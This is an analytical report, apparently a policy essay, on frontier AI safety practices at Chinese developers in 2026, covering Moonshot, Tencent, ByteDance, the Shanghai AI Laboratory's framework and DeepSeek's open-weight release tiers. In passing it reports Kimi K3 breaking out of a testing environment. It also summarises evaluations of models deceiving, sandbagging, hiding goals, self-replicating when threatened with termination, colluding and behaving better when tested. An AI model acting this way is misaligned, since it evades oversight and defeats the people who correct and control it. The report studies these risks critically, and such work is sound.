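Moonshot has explained its cyber limits in more detail than the others. Kimi K3 had attempted every hacking task in the British tests in July and had also broken out of AISI's testing environment, according to Ding and Anderson. It did not attack other companies' websites. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the researchers said the test showed K3 lacked cybersecurity controls.

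Moonshot announced its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found during development that hacking material had got into the text used for mid-training, a stage between a model's general training and its final tuning. It also found hacking material in the practice environments for reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for completing tasks. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general coding work.

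Moonshot then published a comparison, reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, another Reuters story, which ran in The Indian Express. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. The filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures. The unfiltered version also scored close to the maximum, so a harder test might show a bigger difference.

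Even after filtering, K3.1 Pro did better on the test than its predecessor, K3, so someone who downloads it gets a more capable hacking tool. The filtering made the improvement smaller.

Filtering the training material has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because adding a missing ability takes more work than removing refusals. But K3.1 Pro still codes well, so an attacker with suitable data could train it further to add the ability. Li Xiaojian, whose company Fangcun ran the October tests on DeepSeek's V4.1, regards removing offensive material from training as a good balance between cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae.

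In one sentence of the announcement, which reads like the beginning of a policy, Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This identifies a severe risk and sets a limit relative to the capability of the best existing model, which a framework would call the reference model. The limit is very loose. "Absolute frontier" seems to include closed models, and Kimi K3 had fallen well short of the strongest American ones in the British tests. A company that far behind can meet the aim without doing anything. If K3.1 Pro was still well behind in October, Moonshot's filtering went further than its own aim required.

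The company also didn't say how it would measure the frontier, who would make the comparison, or what would happen if a model was ahead. The filtering was a release decision about one model, while the aim is a statement of principle and comes closer to a threshold than anything else non-signatories announced in the autumn of 2026.

### Tencent

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November with similar restrictions. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, also from Reuters, reports that the company limited the cybersecurity material in training to "defensive" content. Tencent filtered out material on writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points).

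Defenders use all of those skills too. Examining a suspicious file takes reverse engineering, for instance, so Tencent's filter probably removed some useful ability from Hy4 along with the dangerous kind. It may also have removed less than one would expect from the list. Moonshot's scores show that a model can keep most of its hacking performance after a similar filter, presumably because so much of hacking is ordinary programming.

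Tencent said that it recognised the possible risks of advanced cyber and biological capabilities and was committed to "a more responsible approach to model training, open-sourcing, and release". Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, was more direct at an event in Hong Kong that month. Ding and Anderson quote him as saying that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, will reach a threshold where they can do real harm. Yao was predicting how the technology would develop, and he gave no level that a Tencent model could be tested against. The filter, as Reuters describes it, covered only hacking, although both Yao and the company had mentioned biology. Like Moonshot, Tencent attached a general statement to a release decision.

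Three big developers made similar announcements within about a month. They may have been imitating one another, or they may have been responding to proposed export controls. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would restrict or ban. Infobae reports that the plan would ban AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft was not yet in force, but a developer that releases its weights worldwide had reason to pay attention to it.

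The timing doesn't fit the draft perfectly either. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro the week after the ministry's proposal, and Tencent released Hy4 less than three weeks after it. Both had filtered material during training, well before release, so Moonshot at least almost certainly made its decision before the draft became public, unless it had advance notice. Zhipu, a signatory, had already reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights in August.

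### ByteDance

ByteDance reorganised its safety work twice in 2026. In August it reportedly formed a top-level department for AI data and safety, equal in rank to Seed, its model research unit, and Douyin, its Chinese short-video service, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). The second department, announced in October, is part of Seed and deals more with severe risks.

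Seed announced the new unit, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, in an internal email, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. Yan Lin heads the unit and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. An existing responsible AI team moved into it, along with some of the people who work on chat models. The unit will write rules for model behaviour, train models to follow them, build safety evaluations, and run protective systems and monitoring. Its work includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and making AI agents safer. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a report in the Chinese newspaper The Paper that no other Chinese frontier laboratory had set up such a department.

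Seed also began a worldwide search for ten researchers, as AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported. The jobs are mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. According to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, Seed promised the team computing capacity and research resources comparable to what its frontier-model teams have. It also promised to audit safety at every stage of development and to seek independent validation from universities and other institutions. The computing capacity would be a substantial commitment if Seed delivers it, but outsiders can't yet check whether it has.

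The reports leave out what the department is allowed to do. 郑, in *字节Seed单设安全部门*, an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, pointed out that ByteDance had not disclosed whether the department can take part in release reviews, demand further tests or block a feature's release. 郑 held up Anthropic's policy as a model because it pairs capability levels with the safeguards they require, and argued that ByteDance now needs to publish mechanisms more than principles: which models it evaluates, where outside testing comes into the release process, and how a bad result changes the release decision.

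The matter is urgent for ByteDance because its models increasingly carry out tasks. Seed2.1, released in June, can handle files, use tools, and write and run code. ByteDance put it into Doubao, its consumer assistant, which had 382 million active users that month, though many of them probably never use it as an agent. 郑 also noted that the department's duties overlap with May 2026 government guidance on AI agents, but doubted that regulation alone explained the reorganisation.

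OpenAI also uses the word "Preparedness" for its safety framework and the team behind it. ByteDance may have borrowed the name, which would be slight evidence that it is emulating a rival. ByteDance has created a department but has not published a framework under that name, and so far no policy or release decision has come with the new department.

### Baidu, StepFun, Huawei and Xiaomi

Much less information is available about the remaining four. SemiAnalysis included Baidu and StepFun, so its finding about dangerous-capability tests applies to both as of mid-September 2026, but the Reuters account gives no separate totals for them. Huawei and Xiaomi were in neither the SemiAnalysis count nor the Future of Life Institute's index. Xiaomi's absence matters more because its open-weight model is about as capable as DeepSeek's. None of the four is among the companies that Bloomberg named in November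 for reducing their models' offensive abilities.

### How the eight companies do on the six-part test

None of these companies has a safety framework, judging by the two assessments and the announcements described above. The table applies the six-part test from the Seoul text to each company. A dash means that these sources describe nothing for that part of the test, which is weaker evidence than a search that found nothing.

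| Company | Named severe risks | Thresholds | Evaluation method | Mitigations tied to thresholds | Condition for stopping | Named decision-maker and public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Hacking | Partly: the best existing model's cyber ability | Partly: one internal test | No: filtered one model, with no stated trigger | Partly: an aim not to release weights beyond that level | – |
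| Tencent | Hacking and biology, in a general statement | – | – | No: filtered one model, with no stated trigger | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | – | Partly: some published results on misalignment | No: withheld one model's weights, with no stated trigger | – | – |
| ByteDance | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | – | Planned | – | Not disclosed | Partly: a named head with undisclosed powers |
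| Baidu, StepFun | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Huawei, Xiaomi | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Moonshot's three "partly" entries rest on one sentence and one benchmark. A stricter reader could mark all three "no", because the sentence states an aim, not a binding commitment. Alibaba's row is the only one supported by an outside search. The Future of Life Institute looked for a published framework in the evidence up to June and reported that there was none.

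## What is in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework?

None of those eight companies has published a safety framework, but a Chinese research institute that also did not sign the Seoul commitments has. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation. The framework has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing a model, evaluating the results, reducing the risk, and governing the whole process.

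### The laboratory and Concordia AI

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the laboratory as a nonprofit. Elmgren, Singer and Guest call it state-backed in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), and Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, has also described the laboratory that way. The laboratory trains the Intern series of models, so it could in principle apply the framework to itself.

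Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise. Its founder and chief executive is Brian Tse, according to the news site Sixth Tone. Concordia AI also tests models on its own risk monitoring platform and publishes an English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In November 2026 it wrote a second framework, this time with Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments.

The laboratory is an imperfect example of a developer adopting a framework without government involvement, because it belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that serves as China's counterpart to the British AISI. The association launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit, and an official of China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs it. Zhou Bowen of the laboratory is one of its leaders. The association's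 founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Five months after the launch, the laboratory published a framework that includes such thresholds, alongside a Shanghai conference at which China's premier presented a plan for governing AI worldwide.

Elmgren and colleagues don't report that any official asked for the framework, and the laboratory's researchers had the idea before the association existed. The researchers' paper *Towards AI-45° Law* (December 2024) described a "yellow line" as a complement to the responsible scaling policy of Anthropic, a competitor of several developers that the laboratory later tested. The laboratory learned from a policy that companies abroad had pioneered, but it has little in common with a company matching its competitors, because it doesn't depend on selling a model. Publishing this kind of document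 also fits the role that the Chinese government has given the association.

The framework was early by Chinese standards. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

### From risk areas to zones

The first stage sorts risks into four domains according to where the threat comes from. The laboratory's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists them:

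- misuse, where outsiders deliberately exploit a model to do harm;
- loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, either because people gradually give up oversight or because the systems undermine it;
- accidents, where an operator's mistake or a model's misjudgment sets off failures in critical infrastructure;
- systemic risks, where wide use of AI fits badly with existing social and economic institutions.

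The framework's second stage sets the thresholds. A red line is an outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to it. To get from an outcome to a scenario, the framework combines three things, abbreviated E-T-C. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the companion that Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu, explains each of them. The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which the model is used, including its users, the local rules and any oversight. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability (C) is what the model must be able to do for the scenario to work. Most attention goes to bottleneck capabilities, whose absence would stop the harm.

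Under the framework, a model's risk can change even if the model does not. A model that answers questions on a monitored website poses a different risk when someone connects it to a company's internal network, because the deployment environment (E) has changed and perhaps the threat source (T) as well.

The third and fourth stages measure a model and put it in a zone. In the laboratory's first evaluation report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), each zone has its own treatment:

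- In the green zone the risk is manageable, and the developer can deploy the model in the ordinary way and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone the developer has to strengthen its mitigations and control the deployment.
- In the red zone it suspends development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

For the yellow zone, the 2026 version of the framework relies on checking who the users are, restricting what goes into and comes out of the hosted model, and overseeing where and how customers deploy it. Nearly all of these measures depend on a hosted service, which makes them a poor fit for China, where the best-known developers give away their models' weights. Governance consists mainly of internal risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability.

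### A worked example: biological weapons

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes one of the framework's red lines for biology as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". No test can measure this directly because it is an outcome in the world, so the next step is to work out how a model could contribute to it.

Suppose someone with some biological training wants to produce a dangerous pathogen but keeps failing in the laboratory. That person is the threat source. The environment is a chatbot, or a downloaded copy of a model, that nobody monitors. The enabling capability is troubleshooting, since the person may already have a published protocol but not know why it fails. A model that can reliably find the mistake removes a bottleneck.

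The framework then prescribes tests for the capability. Its examples include WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills. For the 2025 evaluation, the laboratory ran one task on diagnosing faulty biological protocols and two on hazardous knowledge, one in biology and one in chemistry. On the knowledge tasks, it also recorded how often a model refused to answer.

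In the report's overview, the protocol task is in the green zone and both knowledge tasks are in the yellow zone. For the whole area, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and added that it would need more detailed threat modelling to say more.

Under the framework, developers should control the deployment of yellow-zone models. But anyone could already download 13 of the 18 models in the evaluation, so it was too late for their developers to control deployment.

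The example also shows a weakness in the yellow line. Even with a scenario, benchmarks and scores, the laboratory couldn't tell which side of the line most models were on. This may be partly because it tested knowledge, which is a capability, together with refusals, which are a safeguard.

### The July 2025 evaluation

Six of the 18 models came from Alibaba, four from Meta, two each from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and one each from Google and Mistral. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which developed eight of the models between them, did not sign the Seoul commitments. The laboratory named each model in its published results. For some tests it used Inspect, the British AISI's open-source testing software.

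| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles and autonomous attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Fixing faulty protocols; hazardous knowledge | Most models possibly yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Most green, certain reasoning models yellow |
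| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share its developers' goals while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, certain reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory did not assign collusion a zone because it thought that a single model's capability was not enough to judge a risk that arises among many models. It also found that newer models had gradually worse safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

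The absence of red results deserves some caution. The laboratory said it tested recent frontier models, but it left out several of the strongest closed models of that summer, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the models it did include had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, which makes them useful for studying how risk grows with size but weak evidence about the frontier. The test for uncontrolled AI research looked for a hidden goal, so a model could pass it and still be very good at doing AI research without supervision.

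Even so, it was unusual for a Chinese institution to run such tests. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that China had previously engaged little with risks such as strategic deception and the spread of biological and other weapons. They cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who noted that the laboratory was now studying much the same risks as British and American testers, with similar methods.

### Version 1.5

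The laboratory updated its evaluation on 15 February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 newer models. Six came from non-signatories, with two each from Alibaba and ByteDance and one each from Moonshot and Tencent. The other seven came from Google (two), OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Zhipu and MiniMax. None came from DeepSeek this time.

The report includes tests of models from ByteDance, Moonshot and Tencent, which rarely publish this kind of testing themselves. The choice of models limits its coverage, though. Tencent's entry, Hunyuan-A13B, has 80 billion total parameters but uses 13 billion at a time, and one of ByteDance's two entries has 36 billion parameters. Neither is a good guide to what its developer's most capable system can do.

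The update covers five of the seven areas:

- **Cyber offence.** The team added 17 more complex scenarios to its benchmark of autonomous attacks, which made 32 environments. On separate hacking puzzles, models quickly solved tasks of low and medium difficulty, but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own errors.
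- **Persuasion.** Recent reasoning models were much better at it than the previous generation. A training method that the team proposed cut the shift in opinion by up to 62.36%, without harming the models' general abilities.
- **Deception.** When 1 to 5% of a model's training examples were bad, this was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects.
- **Uncontrolled AI research.** The team studied agents that build up their own memories and tools, and found that they could pick up unsafe shortcuts that way. Safety reminders in the agents' instructions gave only superficial protection.
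- **Self-replication.** A new scenario tested whether a model would copy itself when it faced repeated threats of termination.

The deception result matters particularly for open-weight models, because anyone who retrains a downloaded copy on carelessly collected data could accidentally cause the same effect.

Biology and chemistry were not among the five areas. In its first report, the laboratory had called for a more thorough assessment of them, and it was less sure which zone the models belonged in there than in any other area.

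Unlike those of the 2025 report, the abstract, introduction and overview table of version 1.5 also assign no zones. They describe capabilities, failures and possible remedies, which is useful to researchers. But a developer following the framework needs to know whether its model is green or yellow, and these sections don't classify any of the 13 models. Moonshot, for instance, could not learn from them whether Kimi K2 needed a controlled deployment.

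On 19 July 2026, Concordia AI launched the second version of its separate monitoring platform. According to the headline of the platform's August update, risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed "a key threshold". The May edition had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. These results come from Concordia AI's own tests, and the headlines don't connect the threshold to the laboratory's yellow lines.

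### Version 2.0 and open weights

The laboratory and Concordia AI released version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. In their companion to it, Tse and colleagues describe the same six-stage structure, with red and yellow lines and three zones. They list red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. Chemical safety now appears to have its own entry, whereas the 2025 evaluation combined it with biology. The companion doesn't otherwise compare the two versions, so it is hard to tell from it how much the general text changed.

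The biggest addition of 2026 is the companion. It addresses the problem from the biological example, that many of the framework's measures assume a developer can still control its model after release. Tse and colleagues go through each stage, identify the steps that depend on such control, and propose replacements.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can measure the model's capabilities as customers encounter them, with the filters on. The companion requires a developer of open weights to measure the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of the model by retraining it. Tse and colleagues consider this worst-case testing necessary before any open release. They also recommend testing again whenever the training data, training methods, tools or form of release change materially.

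The framework then groups those who could use the weights into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. Most people can't retrain a frontier model, but one professional team can strip out the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. The framework therefore proposes lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

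The companion adds a fourth consideration, societal resilience (R), which is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. Better cybersecurity and compulsory checks on orders of synthetic DNA would raise it. A model crosses a threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. This makes sense for one country deciding about a service inside its borders, but its meaning is much less clear for weights that people in every country can download, including countries with weak hospitals and hardly any cyber defence. Tse and colleagues refer to "the receiving society", in the singular, and don't explain whose resilience should count.

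Each zone then requires something different of an open-weight developer:

| Zone | Treatment for open weights |
|---|---|
| Green | Full release of the weights, if the risk is acceptable even for versions that others have modified or stripped of safeguards |
| Yellow | Restricted or staged release: access for vetted researchers, approved uses only, or a hosted service while the developer decides about the weights |
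| Red | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

If a developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the companion offers only responses by the wider ecosystem, such as action by the platforms that host copies. Its example of a staged release is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Zhipu widened access and launched the hosted service, and it published the full weights last.

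The yellow row is the strongest part of the companion because it gives a developer an option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It would also have given Alibaba a rule for withholding the weights of its latest Qwen model.

The way the companion scales effort to the size of the risk is more doubtful. A release that exceeds the best closed models calls for the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit. A release "well below the frontier" calls only for simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. There is a good argument for this, since a model adds little danger if its abilities are already cheap and easy to find elsewhere. But the companion doesn't define "well below". A developer that always trails by a few months could claim the lighter treatment for every release, even as its models become more dangerous. The companion partly addresses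 this by warning that small increases in risk can add up across releases and asking developers to review their thresholds periodically.

The companion also leaves out loss of control and systemic risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse. Open release may not make models behave worse, but if a model starts to resist its operators, its developer can't shut down the copies that other people are running.

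### Whom it binds

The framework is a template. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes it as an exemplar for developers to adopt, and the companion document consists of recommendations and an invitation to build on them. The laboratory's two evaluation reports fit that description, since they cover 31 models in total but none of the laboratory's own Intern models. The laboratory has no power to impose a controlled deployment on a yellow-zone model from Alibaba or OpenAI, and the reports don't show it using that power over its own models.

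Three Zhipu employees helped write the companion, though that doesn't commit the company to following the template. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy draws on the framework's red lines.

The framework does better on the six-part test than anything the eight companies have published. It names severe risks in detail and includes an evaluation method that the laboratory has used twice. It ties measures to zones, so a reader can see what changes when a model moves from green to yellow, and it has a condition for stopping in the red zone.

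The thresholds pass with a reservation, because the laboratory itself couldn't apply the yellow line for biology with any confidence in 2025.

The framework fails the sixth part, which requires a named decision-maker and public reporting. It recommends that developers set up risk committees and review boards, but it can't name their members because it is a template for every developer. For its own Intern models, the laboratory could state who decides on each release and publish each model's zone. Until it does, the framework has most of the contents of a safety framework, but no developer has committed to following it.

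## What does DeepSeek's December 2026 policy say?

In December 2026 DeepSeek adopted the red lines of the Shanghai framework, which no developer had been willing to apply to its own models. It also put in writing, for the first time, when it would refuse to publish a model's weights.

### Publication and reported removal

DeepSeek posted the document in its website's transparency centre on the evening of 3 December 2026. The Chinese title describes it as a summary of the company's policy on managing systemic risks from AI, so a longer internal policy presumably exists. The file was gone the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha). The article includes pictures of the transparency centre from both days, but gives no reason for the removal and quotes nobody from DeepSeek. It was published at 17:30 on 4 December, so the summary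 was probably online for less than a day.

No other outlet is known to have reported the removal. The pictures make the report fairly credible, but they don't show whether DeepSeek still follows the policy. A company can take down a summary and keep the rules, and DeepSeek is not known to have cancelled or replaced them. It may have removed the summary to correct the text, in reaction to developers who read the document as the end of its open releases, or only while rearranging its website. No evidence favours any of these explanations.

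DeepSeek published the policy and then apparently withdrew it without comment. Its contents are known from reporters who read it, and 观察者网 worked from a copy that social-media users had saved. The accounts agree on the main points, but they are not all independent, because the same reporter wrote Yicai Global's English article and a longer Chinese one, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

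### The four risk areas

DeepSeek calls the dangers it has in mind "systemic risks" or "frontier risks", and says that they come from the high-impact, dual-use abilities of its models, according to IT之家 (ITHome). This is a broader use of "systemic" than in the Shanghai framework, where the word covers only the poor fit between AI and existing institutions. The accounts by 观察者网 and 刘 describe four areas:

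- **Cyberattack:** the ability to mount large-scale attacks on computer systems.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** whether a model makes it easier to design, develop, acquire, release, spread or use such weapons.
- **Harmful manipulation:** persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or swaying people who make very important decisions.
- **Loss of control:** a model drifts from its intended goals, and people can no longer reliably steer it, change it or shut it down.

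This is a big change from DeepSeek's earlier safety pages and the appendix to its R1 paper, which dealt mostly with harmful text. The list leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, which ByteDance's new safety unit covers. It also has no separate entry for AI that speeds up AI research, though DeepSeek may count that under loss of control.

### What DeepSeek says it will test

DeepSeek describes three kinds of test, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Capability tests measure what a model can do, propensity tests measure what it tends to do, and mitigation tests measure whether the safeguards work. As 刘 reports it, the policy uses deception as an example, distinguishing a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so from one that does so readily. Risk also depends on the tools and resources a model can reach and on where it is deployed.

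DeepSeek promises to assess models during training, at deployment and at major updates, and to keep monitoring their safety in between. If a safety score falls below expectations or fluctuates oddly, the company will look for the cause and change the training data, the training strategy or the detection systems.

If DeepSeek intends to publish a model's weights, the model must also undergo tests in all four areas without service-side guardrails, the filters and monitoring that DeepSeek runs around its hosted models. This matters because testing only the hosted service would have missed nearly all of R1's weakness to jailbreaks.

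Testing a model without its guardrails is still milder than testing the worst case, in which an outsider retrains it. The companion to the Shanghai framework calls for tests of what an outsider could get out of a retrained model, but none of the accounts of DeepSeek's policy mentions such tests. If DeepSeek tests only the model as released, it could mistake a well-trained refusal for a lack of ability.

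Propensity tests are similarly limited. They are informative about a model that DeepSeek hosts, because DeepSeek controls its training, but much less so about published weights, because anyone can train a new tendency into a copy. For open weights, capability should therefore count for more and good behaviour for less. The models may also behave better because they notice the test, as Fangcun AI suspected of DeepSeek's V4.1.

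### Two channels and three tiers

DeepSeek treats its website and API as one release channel and the publication of weights as another, and assesses each separately. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, points out that approval for the hosted service does not carry over to the weights. A model can therefore be available on DeepSeek's servers but never for download. According to Exame, the company wrote that the question is seldom whether to release a model at all, and more often through which channel and under what conditions.

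How strictly DeepSeek treats a model depends on a comparison with other companies' models. There are two reference points in each risk area: the strongest open-weight model, and the frontier model, which is the strongest one available through a controlled channel such as a company's own website. Writing *s* for the new model's capability in an area, *o* for the strongest open-weight model's and *f* for the frontier model's, the tiers are:

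- L1 if *s* < *o*
- L2 if *o* ≤ *s* < *f*
- L3 if *s* ≥ *f*

Each tier has its own conditions for publishing the weights.

| Tier | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes weights |
|---|---|
| L1 | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without guardrails, approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis showing a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

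DeepSeek assigns a separate tier for each area, so a model that trails in general rankings can still reach a high tier for one dangerous skill. According to Inc. Russia (2026), a business news site, a model goes in L3 if it is at the frontier in even one area. The area with the strictest tier determines what happens to the weights.

The L3 rule appears weaker in one translation. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian report, quotes DeepSeek as saying that an open release "may be" called off unless the analysis finds a margin, which makes the rule sound optional. The Chinese reports use a word that means "must not". Most likely, an English version said "may not", which one translator read as a possibility and the others as a ban. The Chinese reading is safer to rely on because IT之家 and 凤凰网 were reading the Chinese document.

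The requirements for offering a model through the hosted service are less clear. L1 models may go into service after the ordinary assessment. At L2 and above, DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis before release, but the reports mention committee approval mainly in connection with weights. If the company judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. It can pause, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

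### Red-line analysis

The tiers determine how much checking a model gets. The red-line analysis is supposed to determine whether the model is too dangerous, regardless of what rivals have released. DeepSeek took the method for this analysis, which combines environment, threat source and capability, from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework and applies it to five red lines. There are five lines for four areas, probably because the Shanghai framework treats chemical and biological risks separately.

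For an L2 or L3 model, DeepSeek would therefore have to ask who might misuse it, in what setting, and whether the model gives them an ability they lacked. It would then subtract the effect of the safeguards to get the residual risk. The safety margin is the distance between the residual risk and the red line.

The framework structures this analysis, but there is no agreed unit for measuring the distance to a red line. According to Actualno, DeepSeek acknowledged that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgment and on an international discussion that has only just begun. That is an accurate description of the field, and it means two competent teams could look at the same model and disagree about whether the margin is "sufficient". The Shanghai laboratory had similar trouble with its yellow line for biology.

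### The ethics committee

DeepSeek has set up an AI science and technology ethics committee to supervise the policy. The committee considers major revisions and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model development, product and operations. It can invite outside experts when it thinks this necessary.

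The committee draws on seven teams and needs at least seven members, so it could have just one person from each. The product and operations teams have an interest in releasing a model, and the model team will have spent months building it. Security and legal staff have reasons to be more careful. All of them work for the company. The reports do not say who chairs the committee, whether it decides by majority, whether management can overrule it, or whether invited experts can vote.

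### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose DeepSeek has finished a model called M and has one test for each risk area, scored from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Area | M | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier model | M's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 62 | 58 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 45 | 52 | 70 | L1 |
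| Harmful manipulation | 71 | 60 | 70 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 41 | 55 | L1 |

M is a fairly ordinary model except that it is unusually persuasive. It scores 71, just above the frontier model's 70, which puts it in L3 for manipulation. DeepSeek therefore must not publish the weights unless it can show a sufficient margin.

DeepSeek now does the red-line analysis. In this example, it measures risk on a scale where the red line is 100, and the committee wants a margin of 20. (These figures are also invented, and the real policy may not use numbers at all.) For manipulation, the hosted service scores 50, because DeepSeek can watch for mass persuasion campaigns and ban the accounts behind them. The weights score 90, because nobody can ban a downloaded copy. For cyberattacks, the service scores 40 and the weights score 70.

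The hosted service therefore has a margin of at least 50 in both areas, and DeepSeek can launch it. The weights have a large enough margin in cyberattack, at 30, but not in manipulation, at 10, so DeepSeek does not release them. It could also train the model to be less persuasive and test M again.

Three months later an American company releases a closed model that scores 78 for manipulation. M's 71 is now below the frontier, so M drops to L2 in that area, although M and its residual risk of 90 haven't changed. The reported requirement of a sufficient, recorded margin applies at L3, but at L2 the committee has to see a red-line analysis and approve the release. It could decide that 90 is acceptable because it is below 100.

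Then another Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that scores 65 for cyberattack and 73 for manipulation. M is now behind the strongest open-weight model in all four areas.

| Moment | Cyberattack | Chemical and biological | Manipulation | Loss of control | M's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M is finished | L2 | L1 | L3 | L1 | Withheld |
| A rival releases a stronger closed model | L2 | L1 | L2 | L1 | Committee may approve |
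| A rival publishes stronger weights | L1 | L1 | L1 | L1 | DeepSeek may publish after the ordinary assessment |

In the last row, nobody has to do a red-line analysis. A sensible committee would remember that it had found M too risky, and the ordinary assessment might also catch the problem, but nothing in the reported rules makes an earlier finding carry over.

### What relative thresholds can and cannot do

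Nobody can take back published weights, so the strongest open-weight model only gets stronger, and the frontier rises as well. M's tier in the example can therefore fall over time even if its scores stay the same. It would rise only if DeepSeek replaced the references or the tests, or discovered that it had underestimated M.

There is a good argument for letting this happen. Once a more persuasive model is free to download, a propagandist has no reason to prefer M, so keeping M private protects hardly anyone and deprives researchers and businesses of it. On this view, the goal is to control the additional danger a release creates, and comparing a model with what is already available is a reasonable way to estimate that danger.

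Relative tiers are also practical, because DeepSeek can classify a model by running the same test on two models and comparing the results, without first deciding how much biological knowledge is too much. The tiers adjust as the technology advances, and they reserve the resource-intensive red-line analysis for releases that might be more capable than what the public can already download. If DeepSeek itself had the strongest open-weight model, every better successor would automatically go to L2 and get that analysis.

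But the argument from additional danger depends on the reference model being a full substitute for the new one. A single score per area can hide the fact that a model is behind overall in cyberattack but ahead in one step of an attack, and that step might be the one a criminal was missing. A comparison of capabilities would also not reflect cost, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro was far cheaper to run than the Claude Opus models in the British hacking tests. The strongest open model may also differ from area to area, in which case a new release could combine abilities that were previously available only separately.

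My example also shows that the least careful company publishing strong weights controls DeepSeek's standard. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without testing it, DeepSeek's L1 grows to include everything up to that model's level. But if Alibaba keeps holding back its best Qwen weights and Moonshot keeps filtering hacking material from Kimi, the open reference rises more slowly, and the strict rules apply to DeepSeek sooner.

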